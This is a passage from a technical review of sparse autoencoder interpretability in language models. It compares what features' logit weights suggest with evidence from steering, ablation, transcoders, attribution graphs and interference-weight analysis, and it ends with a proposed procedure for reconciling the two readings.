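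| 5 | +3.4 | +3.0 |
| 20 | +18.4 | +3.0 |

If the feature's activation never exceeds 2 in real text, the feature promotes B there. Steering at 20 makes the model write A, as the logit weights suggest, so someone who tries it may wrongly conclude that those weights describe what the feature does in real text.

This may also explain part of the pattern in the output scores. In the first half of Gemma, adding a feature at ten times its largest activation was rarely enough to promote the listed tokens in the output, since many layers follow and can outweigh the addition. In the last third, few layers remain, so an addition of the same relative size more easily determines the output. Output scores would then rise with depth even if the features' ordinary roles did not change. The same argument applies to TokenChange. The researchers noticed that its descriptions often resembled VocabProj's, which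 might mean that direct and total effects agree, or only that they agree at high activations.

Steering also activates the feature in contexts where it would normally be inactive. The prompt "In my experience," is useful because it favours no topic, but most features would never fire on it. A successful result shows what the decoder direction can do in a neutral context, but a feature's normal role depends on the contexts in which its encoder activates it.

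A failed steering attempt is also ambiguous, because features need different amounts of steering. Khan, Channawar and colleagues, in *Look Before You Steer*, found that the geometry of an SAE's decoder directions partly predicts how much steering a feature needs for a fixed change in behaviour. They used the number of close neighbours and the cosine with the nearest ones, and found rank correlations of up to 0.546 in absolute value. A single fixed strength may therefore be too weak for one feature and destructive for another. Varying the feature's activation from zero to its natural maximum, on passages where it fires, is more informative. If the list's predictions hold only above that maximum, the list describes the intervention better than the feature's normal effect.

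### Removing features that respond to a single word

Ablation stays closer to the model's normal operation because it removes an activation the model produced itself. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, from July 2026, applies it to features that fire on one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangular". The 89% top-token match mentioned earlier (12% for features that respond to several things) measures agreement between the list and the feature's input, so the study used ablation to test whether the feature affects the word's logit.

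For the ablations, the researchers selected features whose decoder direction lines up with one token's input embedding much better than with any other's. They ran the models on 4,096 sequences of web text, subtracted $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ wherever a feature was active, and averaged the change in that token's final logit. They compared each feature with others from the same SAE that had similar activations. The experiment covered every layer in seven combinations of model and SAE:

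| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Median logit change, single-token features | Median logit change, comparison features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
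| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

Removing single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing comparison features in 178 of 208 layers. This is evidence that the sign of the logit weights predicts the direction of the effect, but most of the effects are tiny. A logit change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about 0.24%. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model where the median effect is large enough to matter, lowering the odds by about 31%.

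The means are larger than the medians because a minority of features have much stronger effects. For GemmaScope features in Gemma-2-2B, the mean change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last. The paper concludes that the damage grows with depth, which holds for the Gemma models but not for Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the mean was −1.83 in layer 1 (counting from 0), mostly between −0.3 and −1.0 in layers 2 to 29, and −0.11 in layer 30. In the Gemma models, removing early features disturbed the intermediate readouts downstream 4 to 16 times as much as removing late ones, so early features had more of an effect through later layers.

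The token in these tests is also usually the one the model has just read, and that token is seldom a likely next word. The results show that a listed token tends to move in the expected direction, but they can't show that promoting it is the feature's main function.

The paper's other main claim is that LlamaScope features are redundant. After ablating a feature, the researchers applied the logit lens at the same layer and checked whether the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. It did for 96% to 98% of LlamaScope features, but for only 62% to 71% of GemmaScope features in the Gemma-2 models. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to how the SAEs were trained. But the LlamaScope SAEs all come from Llama-type models, so the two groups differ in the underlying model as well.

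Separate input and output embeddings may explain much of the difference. The study chose features by their alignment with a token's input embedding, which in Llama-3.1-8B is almost unrelated to the token's unembedding vector. Removing such a feature may therefore hardly change the token's rank under the logit lens, even if no other feature plays the same role. Yet the token's final logit fell much more in Llama-3.1-8B than in any other model. This would be expected if these features have little direct effect on the token and later layers supply most of the total effect. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require measuring the direct and total effects of the same features.

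### One feature removed in many contexts

An average over passages can hide large differences between them. In *Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis*, Hoang and colleagues remove the same feature in up to 64 contexts and study how the resulting logit changes vary. They scale the change in each context $c$ to length one, giving a direction $\mathbf{v}_c$, and compute the average cosine between pairs of contexts:

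$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\mathbf{v}_a\cdot\mathbf{v}_b$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always changes the logits in the same proportions, and close to 0 if the changes in different contexts are unrelated.

This number limits how well any fixed token list can do. The logit weights are one fixed vector, and so are the J-lens weights. The average cosine between a fixed vector and the feature's effects is highest when the vector points along the mean of the $\mathbf{v}_c$, and the maximum is the length of that mean:

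$$\text{average cosine}\;\le\;\sqrt{C+\frac{1-C}{n}}$$

With 64 contexts, the limit is 0.90 if $C=0.8$, 0.51 if $C=0.25$, and 0.125 if $C=0$. A better correction for later layers can't raise this limit, which comes from using one list for every context.

Hoang and colleagues applied the method to three SAEs on the stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They chose two kinds of features. *Value-like* features help the model to recall a stored fact, in this case which country a city is in. *Pointer-like* features are active in nearly all examples of tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence. For each feature with at least eight usable contexts, they looked for a consistent direction, then for progressively looser patterns. The totals across the three SAEs are as follows:

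| Pattern of logit changes | Value-like | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| One line with both signs, or several distinct directions | 26 | 0 |
| Spread over a few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern supported | 5,960 | 159 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only about 0.2% of the value-like features and 1% of the pointer-like features have one consistent direction. A pointer-like feature that helps to copy a word should raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so averaging its effects would give a list of whatever words happened to be in the sample. No list of tokens will describe such a feature well, though "copies the answer from earlier in the prompt" may. These features still matter. In a task where the model has to find the label that goes with certain words, removing nine of them together from one SAE cut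 accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparison features left it at 93.6% on average.

For value-like features, the method may make token lists look worse than they are, because it compares changes over the whole vocabulary, where many small shifts can outweigh a few large ones. Suppose a feature always raises the same ten tokens by 2, while the other 256,000 or so shift at random with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ten tokens contribute 40 to the squared length of the change and the small shifts contribute 640, so the average cosine between contexts is about 0.06. The method would class this feature as diffuse, although its top-ten list is right in every context, with those tokens 40 standard deviations above the rest. Reporting how often the same tokens appear at the top in different contexts would help.

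The selection of features is another reason for caution. For one SAE, the procedure chose 12,900 value-like features, about a fifth of the dictionary, and it is hard to believe that so many are mainly about countries. Hoang and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions from the features without a supported pattern, which are more than half of the total. Even among the value-like features with some label, only 0.5% have one consistent direction. All of these results come from one layer in the middle of one model, where Liu and Deng found coherent lists to be least common.

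### When removing a feature changes little

Ablating a feature may hardly change the output even if the feature is important and its logit weights are right, because self-repair can offset the loss and other features may carry the same information.

Redundancy affects some measurements more than others. On the direct path, contributions to a logit add up, so removing one of two similar features lowers the logit by that feature's full share. The prediction may still barely change. If the correct token leads a single rival by 8 logits and the feature supplies 2 of them, removing the feature lowers the token's probability from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Accuracy and rank would stay the same, even though the logit would fall by exactly the amount the logit weights predict. Redundancy can also hide effects on logits that pass through later layers. For example, a neuron that switches on when either of two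 features is present stays on if only one is removed.

The size of an ablation effect also depends on how the SAE divides up the activation. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares four SAEs trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with the same dictionary size but different numbers of features active at once. Removing a single-token feature changed its token's logit by −0.152 on average with 25 active features, and by −0.036 with 100. The model was the same each time, so the smaller change can't mean that the model relies less on the token. SAEs that control sparsity with a threshold instead of a fixed number of active features showed no such trend. In another comparison, removing the feature for "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22 changed the logit by −0.38 with one SAE and by −2.72 with another.

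Removing several related features together tests for redundancy better than removing one at a time, if one also removes equally active sets of features for comparison, as Hoang and colleagues did. A large effect shows that the model uses the information the features carry, but not that each feature is necessary.

Repeating the ablation with the later layers' outputs fixed at their original values tests whether those layers cancel a feature's direct effect. Each token's logit should then fall by $f_i\,\ell_{i,v}$, apart from the effect of the final normalization. If it does, but the fall disappears when the later layers' outputs can change, the logit weights describe the direct path correctly and the later layers cancel the effect. If the predicted fall doesn't appear with the later layers fixed, the likely cause is an error in the calculation, such as a missing output matrix or normalization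 gain.

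## Tracing a feature's circuit and comparing it with its logit weights

Fixing the later layers' outputs shows whether they change a feature's effect, but not which layers change it or what they respond to. In the toy models, researchers traced features by linearizing one or two MLP layers. Larger models have dozens, and each linearized layer adds error and ties the result more closely to one prompt.

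### Transcoders

A *transcoder* avoids the gradient by standing in for the MLP layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on GPT-2 small and on two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. An SAE rebuilds its own input, whereas a transcoder takes the MLP layer's input $\mathbf{m}$ and predicts the layer's output:

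$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{m}+b_i),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{m})\approx\mathbf{b}_d+\sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training penalizes the squared error, and it also penalizes the size of the activations so that only a few features are active at once. The encoder direction $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ are both vectors in the residual stream space, so a transcoder feature's logit weights are $W_U\mathbf{d}_i$, with no output matrix in between.

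Now take feature $i$ in one layer and feature $k$ in a later one. Feature $i$ adds $z_i\mathbf{d}_i$ to the stream, and the score of feature $k$ is the stream's dot product with $\mathbf{e}_k$, so feature $i$ contributes

$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the prompt}}\;\underbrace{(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_k)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

If the fixed weight is 0.5 and feature $i$ fires at 4, it adds 2 to the score of feature $k$. On a prompt where feature $i$ is silent it adds nothing, but the weight is still 0.5. Linearization doesn't allow this separation, because the gradient itself changes with the prompt. (The formula has no term for normalization, whose scale also varies.)

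Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain the advantage with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another prompt. With transcoders, one can compare the fixed weights connecting each surname feature to the later one. De-embedding also becomes a dot product, $\mathbf{t}_v\cdot\mathbf{e}_k$. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest dot products include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

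A transcoder is an imperfect substitute for an MLP layer, but it did no worse than an SAE by the researchers' measures. They rated 50 random features of each kind from one Pythia layer, without knowing which kind each feature was, and found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well for a given sparsity, though the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* combines SAEs and transcoders in GPT-2 small, which makes the paths through MLP layers and through the information that attention heads copy strictly linear.

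In a series of blind case studies, Dunefsky and colleagues tested whether they could use circuits to work out what activates random features from the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, without seeing any text. They could trace circuits on prompts known only by number and use any calculation from the weights. For feature 355, the circuit led back to first-layer features for semicolons at the current position, years just before it and an opening bracket further back. Another contributing feature drew on first-layer features for surnames. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons between citations, and its top examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because first-layer features reveal much of a prompt's text, six of the studies also ruled out using those features' activations.

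Transcoders make it easy to compare a feature's input and output lists. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small favours endings above 37. Dunefsky and colleagues ran this prompt with all 100 two-digit endings for the first year, and examined the three features in the second-last MLP layer whose activations varied most. These features respond most to years just below the ones they promote. Either list alone would suggest that the features represent numbers, but together the lists show that they help to compute "greater than".

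Another feature in that layer is harder to explain from its logit weights. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the features that varied most and measured how strongly the model still favoured valid years. This preference weakened sharply when they included the 24th feature, which raises the logits of all 100 endings about equally. They suggest that this near-uniform boost might explain the drop, but an exactly equal boost can't change the odds between two years. The cause may be the small differences between the boosts, the final normalization or the one layer that follows.

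### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of tracing to whole predictions in *Circuit Tracing*. An *attribution graph* maps how features affect one another and the output for one prompt. They built these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model.

They used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for that layer's MLP output and for each later one. When the largest of these replaced the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. (They had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.)

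That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular prediction, so they correct the substitute separately for each prompt. They add an *error node* wherever the features fail to rebuild an MLP layer's output, and they hold the attention patterns and normalization scales at their original values. The result is a *local replacement model* that matches every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. Its only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation threshold, so the direct effect of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is

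$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $h_t$ is the target's score before the threshold. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ sums all paths through the residual stream and through the information attention heads copy that don't pass through another feature. The sources also include token embeddings and error nodes, and the final targets are logits.

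The exact match doesn't show that the two models work the same way, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

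$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Suppose feature F supplies 20% of a logit's input directly, feature G supplies the other 80%, and F supplies half of G's input. F's influence on the logit is then $0.2+0.8\times0.5=0.6$, three times its direct share. Because the calculation ignores signs, a feature with high influence may either raise or lower the logit.

They compared these scores with the effects of ablating features in the original model. Influence predicted the change in output much better than direct edges to the logits. This is evidence against relying on the direct effect alone, although the direct edges also include paths through attention heads, which logit weights leave out. Between pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablation.

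Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A long chain of features in a graph is therefore a hypothesis to test. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

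The graphs also show what attention heads copy but not why they attend where they do, so a feature that works by redirecting attention could be missing from a graph or look unimportant in it. Liu and Deng's query and key projections partly fill this gap, but only for the next layer. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, include attention scores in a full account of a one-layer model's weights. They treat each score as a product of a query side and a key side, and estimate how much the individual weights behind it affect the output.

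Researchers can apply the method to open models without implementing it from scratch. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that generates the graphs, and a viewer for them hosted by Neuronpedia. The library also lets users set features to chosen values to check a graph against the model's output.

### Features named by trigger and features named by output

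Anyone who labels the nodes of an attribution graph has to decide whether to describe each feature by what activates it or by what it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues label *input features*, which are common in early layers, by the tokens that activate them. They give *output features*, which are common in late layers, labels such as "say DAG", based on the tokens those features promote. For more abstract features in between, they may use the activating text, the promoted tokens and the connections to other features. They note that the lists of promoted tokens are usually more meaningful in later layers.

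Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which both kinds of label appear. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, and both paths lead to "say Austin" features. Logit weights would be a natural way to identify the "say Austin" features, but they could easily fail to show what the Texas features do here, since part of the Texas features' effect on "Austin" passes through other features.

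To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". These tests are stronger evidence than the graph, especially where they change the model's answer. Some effects on intermediate features are less informative, because the method holds part of the network at the altered values, which guarantees that the graph's predictions are correct there.

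Ameisen and colleagues describe a test that separates direct from indirect effects more explicitly. Their 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" act mostly through "say DA_" and similar features in layer 13 and beyond. They suppressed the "Analytics" features over a range of layers and kept other features in that range from responding. They expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as the range approached the last layer, because a longer range blocks more of the indirect path.

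A feature can also promote a word that the model won't write until much later. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model began the new line, and fed into "say rabbit" features at the end of it. Steering the "rabbit" and "habit" features changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. If "rabbit" had the largest logit weight for such a feature, it would be the word the feature promotes but not the next word the model writes. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

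A cross-layer feature writes directly to many MLP outputs, so its promoted tokens can include effects that would take several steps with ordinary transcoders. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. A cross-layer feature's token list therefore isn't directly comparable with the logit weights of an SAE feature from the same layer, even if both fire on the same text.

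### Weights that never matter in practice

An attribution graph includes only features that are active on its prompt. Fixed weights apply to every prompt, but many of the connections have no practical effect. Two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active on the same text. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest had no evident relation to games.

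*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces this to the stream having fewer dimensions than features. If five features share two dimensions and are spaced evenly around a circle, as they are in some small trained models, each feature has a weight of 1 with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. The four weights with other features are *interference weights*, which either don't help the model or make its predictions worse.

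Olah and colleagues point out that logit weights should contain interference for the same reason. They trained a toy model to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, and the histogram of its weights resembled those of real features' logit weights. In two such models trained from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference in one was unrelated to the interference in the other. In a more complicated toy model, useful weights and interference overlapped in size, so no cutoff would separate them. The researchers present these results as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in them.

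Turner and colleagues found interference in a small language model trained on real text. The model's largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The path goes directly from an input token to a logit, so an error in an SAE or transcoder can't be causing the interference.

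The largest logit weights matched the text a feature fires on in some cases but not in others. One feature that fires on Chinese text has its largest weights on a Chinese full stop and on fragments of Chinese characters. Another fires on the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are on Arabic script.

To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measure each weight's *helpfulness*, the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it. This is expensive for most kinds of weight, so they also estimate *effectiveness*, the size of a weight's effect on the predicted probabilities. For the weight $\ell_v$ between one feature and one logit, their formula works out as

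$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_v(1-p_v)\,f^2\,\ell_v^{\,2}\,\big]$$

where $f$ is the feature's activation, $p_v$ the model's probability for the token, and the average runs over a corpus. Suppose a feature fires at 1. A weight of 3 on a token with a probability of one in a million gives an effectiveness of 0.0000045, while a weight of 0.5 on a token with a probability of 0.2 gives 0.02. The smaller weight is more than 4,000 times as effective.

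Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down and put plausible continuations such as "T" and "E" at the top. For the European-language feature, the Arabic tokens also dropped, but some harmful weights stayed among the most effective. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of the model's weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. Effectiveness therefore helps filter out weights that do little, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a weight is useful.

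For connections between features, Ameisen and colleagues use a simpler correction based on how often the features are active together. With $V_{ij}$ the fixed weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, they compute

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}=V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}$$

The result is zero if the two never fire together. This method made many more of the games feature's top connections interpretable, but it can rank a tiny weight highly if the features often fire together. It also handles inhibition poorly, because if feature $i$ reliably switches off feature $j$, the two will seldom fire together.

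Fixed weights on the input side can also mislead. Turner and colleagues describe a feature that fires on line breaks in blocks of code, yet its weight from the line-break token is small. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but an opposite contribution through attention almost cancels them. Attention supplies most of the signal that the text is code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep the feature from firing on those tokens. A de-embedding list of its top tokens would not show this, because the current token affects the feature mainly by inhibiting it.

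### The "board" feature

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a feature for which the logit weights, ablation and circuit all agree. It comes from an SAE on the attention output in the second and last layer of GELU-2L. The feature supports *induction*, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "board" followed "black" earlier, the feature fires on the next "black", where "board" is likely to come next.

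The feature's decoder direction, passed through the attention output matrix and the unembedding, has "board" as its top token. The researchers then removed the feature wherever it fired in 10 million tokens of text and recorded the change in loss. Examples where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total increase. This supports the logit-weight reading, though it doesn't show how far the logit of "board" fell. Promoting "board" alone would not explain the other 18%, because removing a feature that did only that should slightly improve predictions of other words.

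Tracing the feature's inputs led to the same conclusion. One attention head, known to perform induction, accounted for 94% of the variance in the heads' contributions. Most of the variance across source tokens came from earlier occurrences of "board", and this share rose above 99.9% for activations over 5. The head copies "board" from earlier in the text, and the feature then promotes it.

The researchers also tested two alternative explanations. If the feature served induction in general, it would fire throughout a repeated random sequence, but it fired only where "board" was due next. If it fired whenever the model predicted "board", it would fire after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", but it did so only when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. The logit weights alone would not have shown whether the feature predicts "board" by induction or in general.

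A simple rule for detecting the pattern matched the feature's strong activations well, but the feature also fired weakly on other text. In a million tokens, the rule found 68 places where the pattern was present but the feature did not fire. The researchers checked them all and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because another repeated pattern was stronger.

They found 586 more features that depend mainly on the same head, and tested whether each fires just before repeats of its top token but not before the token's first occurrence. By their criterion, 450 of the 586 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that depend little on that head. So the top logit weight usually identifies the trigger for features computed by this head, because the head promotes the token it copies.

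Agreement was also more likely here than for most features, because only one MLP layer comes between the feature and the unembedding, which leaves less scope for later layers to change its effect, and because the token it promotes is the one the head copies. Another feature from the same SAE fires in questions that begin with "Which" and promotes question marks, not a copied token. Tracing leads back to the word "Which", so the feature's two lists have nothing in common, but both make sense once the circuit is known.

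### A procedure for comparing the two readings

The methods described so far suggest a way to compare a feature's logit weights with its circuit. This procedure combines ideas from the cited work but is not an established standard, and choosing its thresholds requires judgement.

1. Compute the logit weights with the correct output matrix and normalization gains, centre them, and plot the whole distribution. Note how far the top tokens stand out and test whether larger sets of tokens have moved together. Write down which tokens the feature should raise or lower and what probably triggers it, before looking at any text.

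2. Collect passages on which the feature fires, from its weakest activations to its strongest. Use some to describe the trigger and put the rest aside for the measurements in step 4.

3. Trace the inputs with transcoders or linearization. Put surprising tokens into new prompts to see whether the feature fires, and ablate any attention head or layer whose score seems too low.

4. On the passages set aside, measure the direct and total effects of removing the feature.

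5. Find the later components that account for any difference between the two effects.

6. Patch the paths through those components, and repeat the test with matched control features.

For step 4, let $\mathbf{z}_c$ be the logits in passage $c$. Let $\mathbf{z}_c^{-}$ be the logits after removing the feature, and $\mathbf{z}_c^{-,\text{fixed}}$ the logits after removing it with the outputs of all later layers fixed. Then

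$$\text{total}_c=\mathbf{z}_c-\mathbf{z}_c^{-},\qquad \text{direct}_c=\mathbf{z}_c-\mathbf{z}_c^{-,\text{fixed}},\qquad \text{later layers}_c=\text{total}_c-\text{direct}_c$$

All three are lists with one number per token. One should centre them like the logit weights and report them separately for each passage. Apart from normalization, the direct effect should equal the logit weights multiplied by the feature's activation. Measuring the loss as well shows whether the feature helps the model predict the tokens on its list.

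In step 5, one can repeat the ablation while holding a single later component at its original output. The change in the total effect shows how much that component matters. These changes need not sum to the total effect, because components affect one another. Attribution scores can reduce the number of components to test, but it helps to include a few with low scores in case the approximation missed an important one.

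A good control feature comes from the same SAE as the tested feature and is active at the same position. Unlike the controls in Liu and Deng's ablations, it is also similar to the tested feature in both activation and decoder length. One should measure each feature on both features' top tokens.

The measurements can disagree in several ways, and each points to a different next test:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
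|---|---|---|
| The top tokens barely stand out from the rest | Interference, or an effect spread over a large set | Test sets of tokens, then rank by effectiveness |
| The top tokens stand out but are never plausible where the feature fires | Interference, or rare tokens that training hardly penalizes | Rank by effectiveness and measure the loss on removing the feature |
| The list makes sense but doesn't suggest the trigger, and direct and total effects agree | The feature responds to one thing and promotes another | Test the trigger on new prompts and report both descriptions |
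| The list repeats the trigger in a model with tied embeddings | The feature preserves the current token | Check whether removing it affects words that usually follow |
| The measured direct effect doesn't match the logit weights | A missing matrix or gain, or a change in normalization | Recompute with the normalization scale fixed |
| The direct effect matches the list but the total effect is much smaller | Later layers erase the output or compensate for its removal | Hold later components fixed one at a time |
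| The total effect falls on tokens outside the list | Later layers turn the feature into something else | Trace and patch the paths to those tokens |
| The total effect varies between passages | The feature redirects attention or copies from the text | Measure attention changes and group the passages |
| All logits shrink together | The feature acts through the final normalization | Compare runs with the scale free and fixed |
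| Tracing finds a component unimportant but ablation doesn't | The linear approximation fails, or the trace omits attention scores | Patch with several replacement prompts |
| Steering raises the listed tokens but ablation has little effect | Steering is too strong, or other features are redundant | Steer within the natural range and remove related features together |

A feature's logit weights can mislead for several reasons at once. Interference in particular is hard to confirm, because a second SAE trained on the same model could find the same decoder direction and would then give the same misleading weights. Olah and colleagues' comparison needed a second model, which is rarely an option when the model being studied is large.

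### The "'t" feature under this procedure

The "'t" feature is a useful test case because its list, "s" and punctuation with a closing quotation mark, gave no hint that it fires on negative contractions. The original study covered some of the steps:

| Step | Status | Result or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from logit weights | Partly done | The study lists the top tokens but gives no histogram, and no prediction made before seeing examples |
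| Examine the full activation range | Done | Strong on "'t", weaker on "dont" and "didnt" |
| Trace the inputs | Partly done | The direct path finds "'t" and negations; the role of attention is unclear |
| Measure direct and total effects | Not done | The two should agree, because no layer follows |
| Find later components | Does not apply | There are none |
| Patch paths, with controls | Partly done | Replacing the attention output on one pair of prompts changed the activation by 1.12; no control feature |

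The result best fits the row in which a feature responds to one thing and promotes another, but nobody has excluded interference.

An ablation like the one for "board" would help to decide. A researcher would remove the feature wherever it fires in fresh text and record which next tokens become harder to predict. If most of the extra loss came from "s" and closing quotation marks, the list would fairly describe what the feature contributes. If it came from common verbs such as "know" and "want", the top of the list would be a poor summary. Those verbs could have modest weights but high probabilities after "don't", and a ranking by effectiveness would move them up. Repeating the measurements on another feature active at the same "'t" would show whether the pattern is specific to this one.

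Attention's role could be tested separately, as suggested earlier, by putting "'t" after an unrelated word such as "table". If the feature's score were lower there than after "don" or "won", we could then restore each attention head's original output, one at a time, to see which head raises the score again. Repeating this over many pairs of prompts would also show whether the change of 1.12 was typical.
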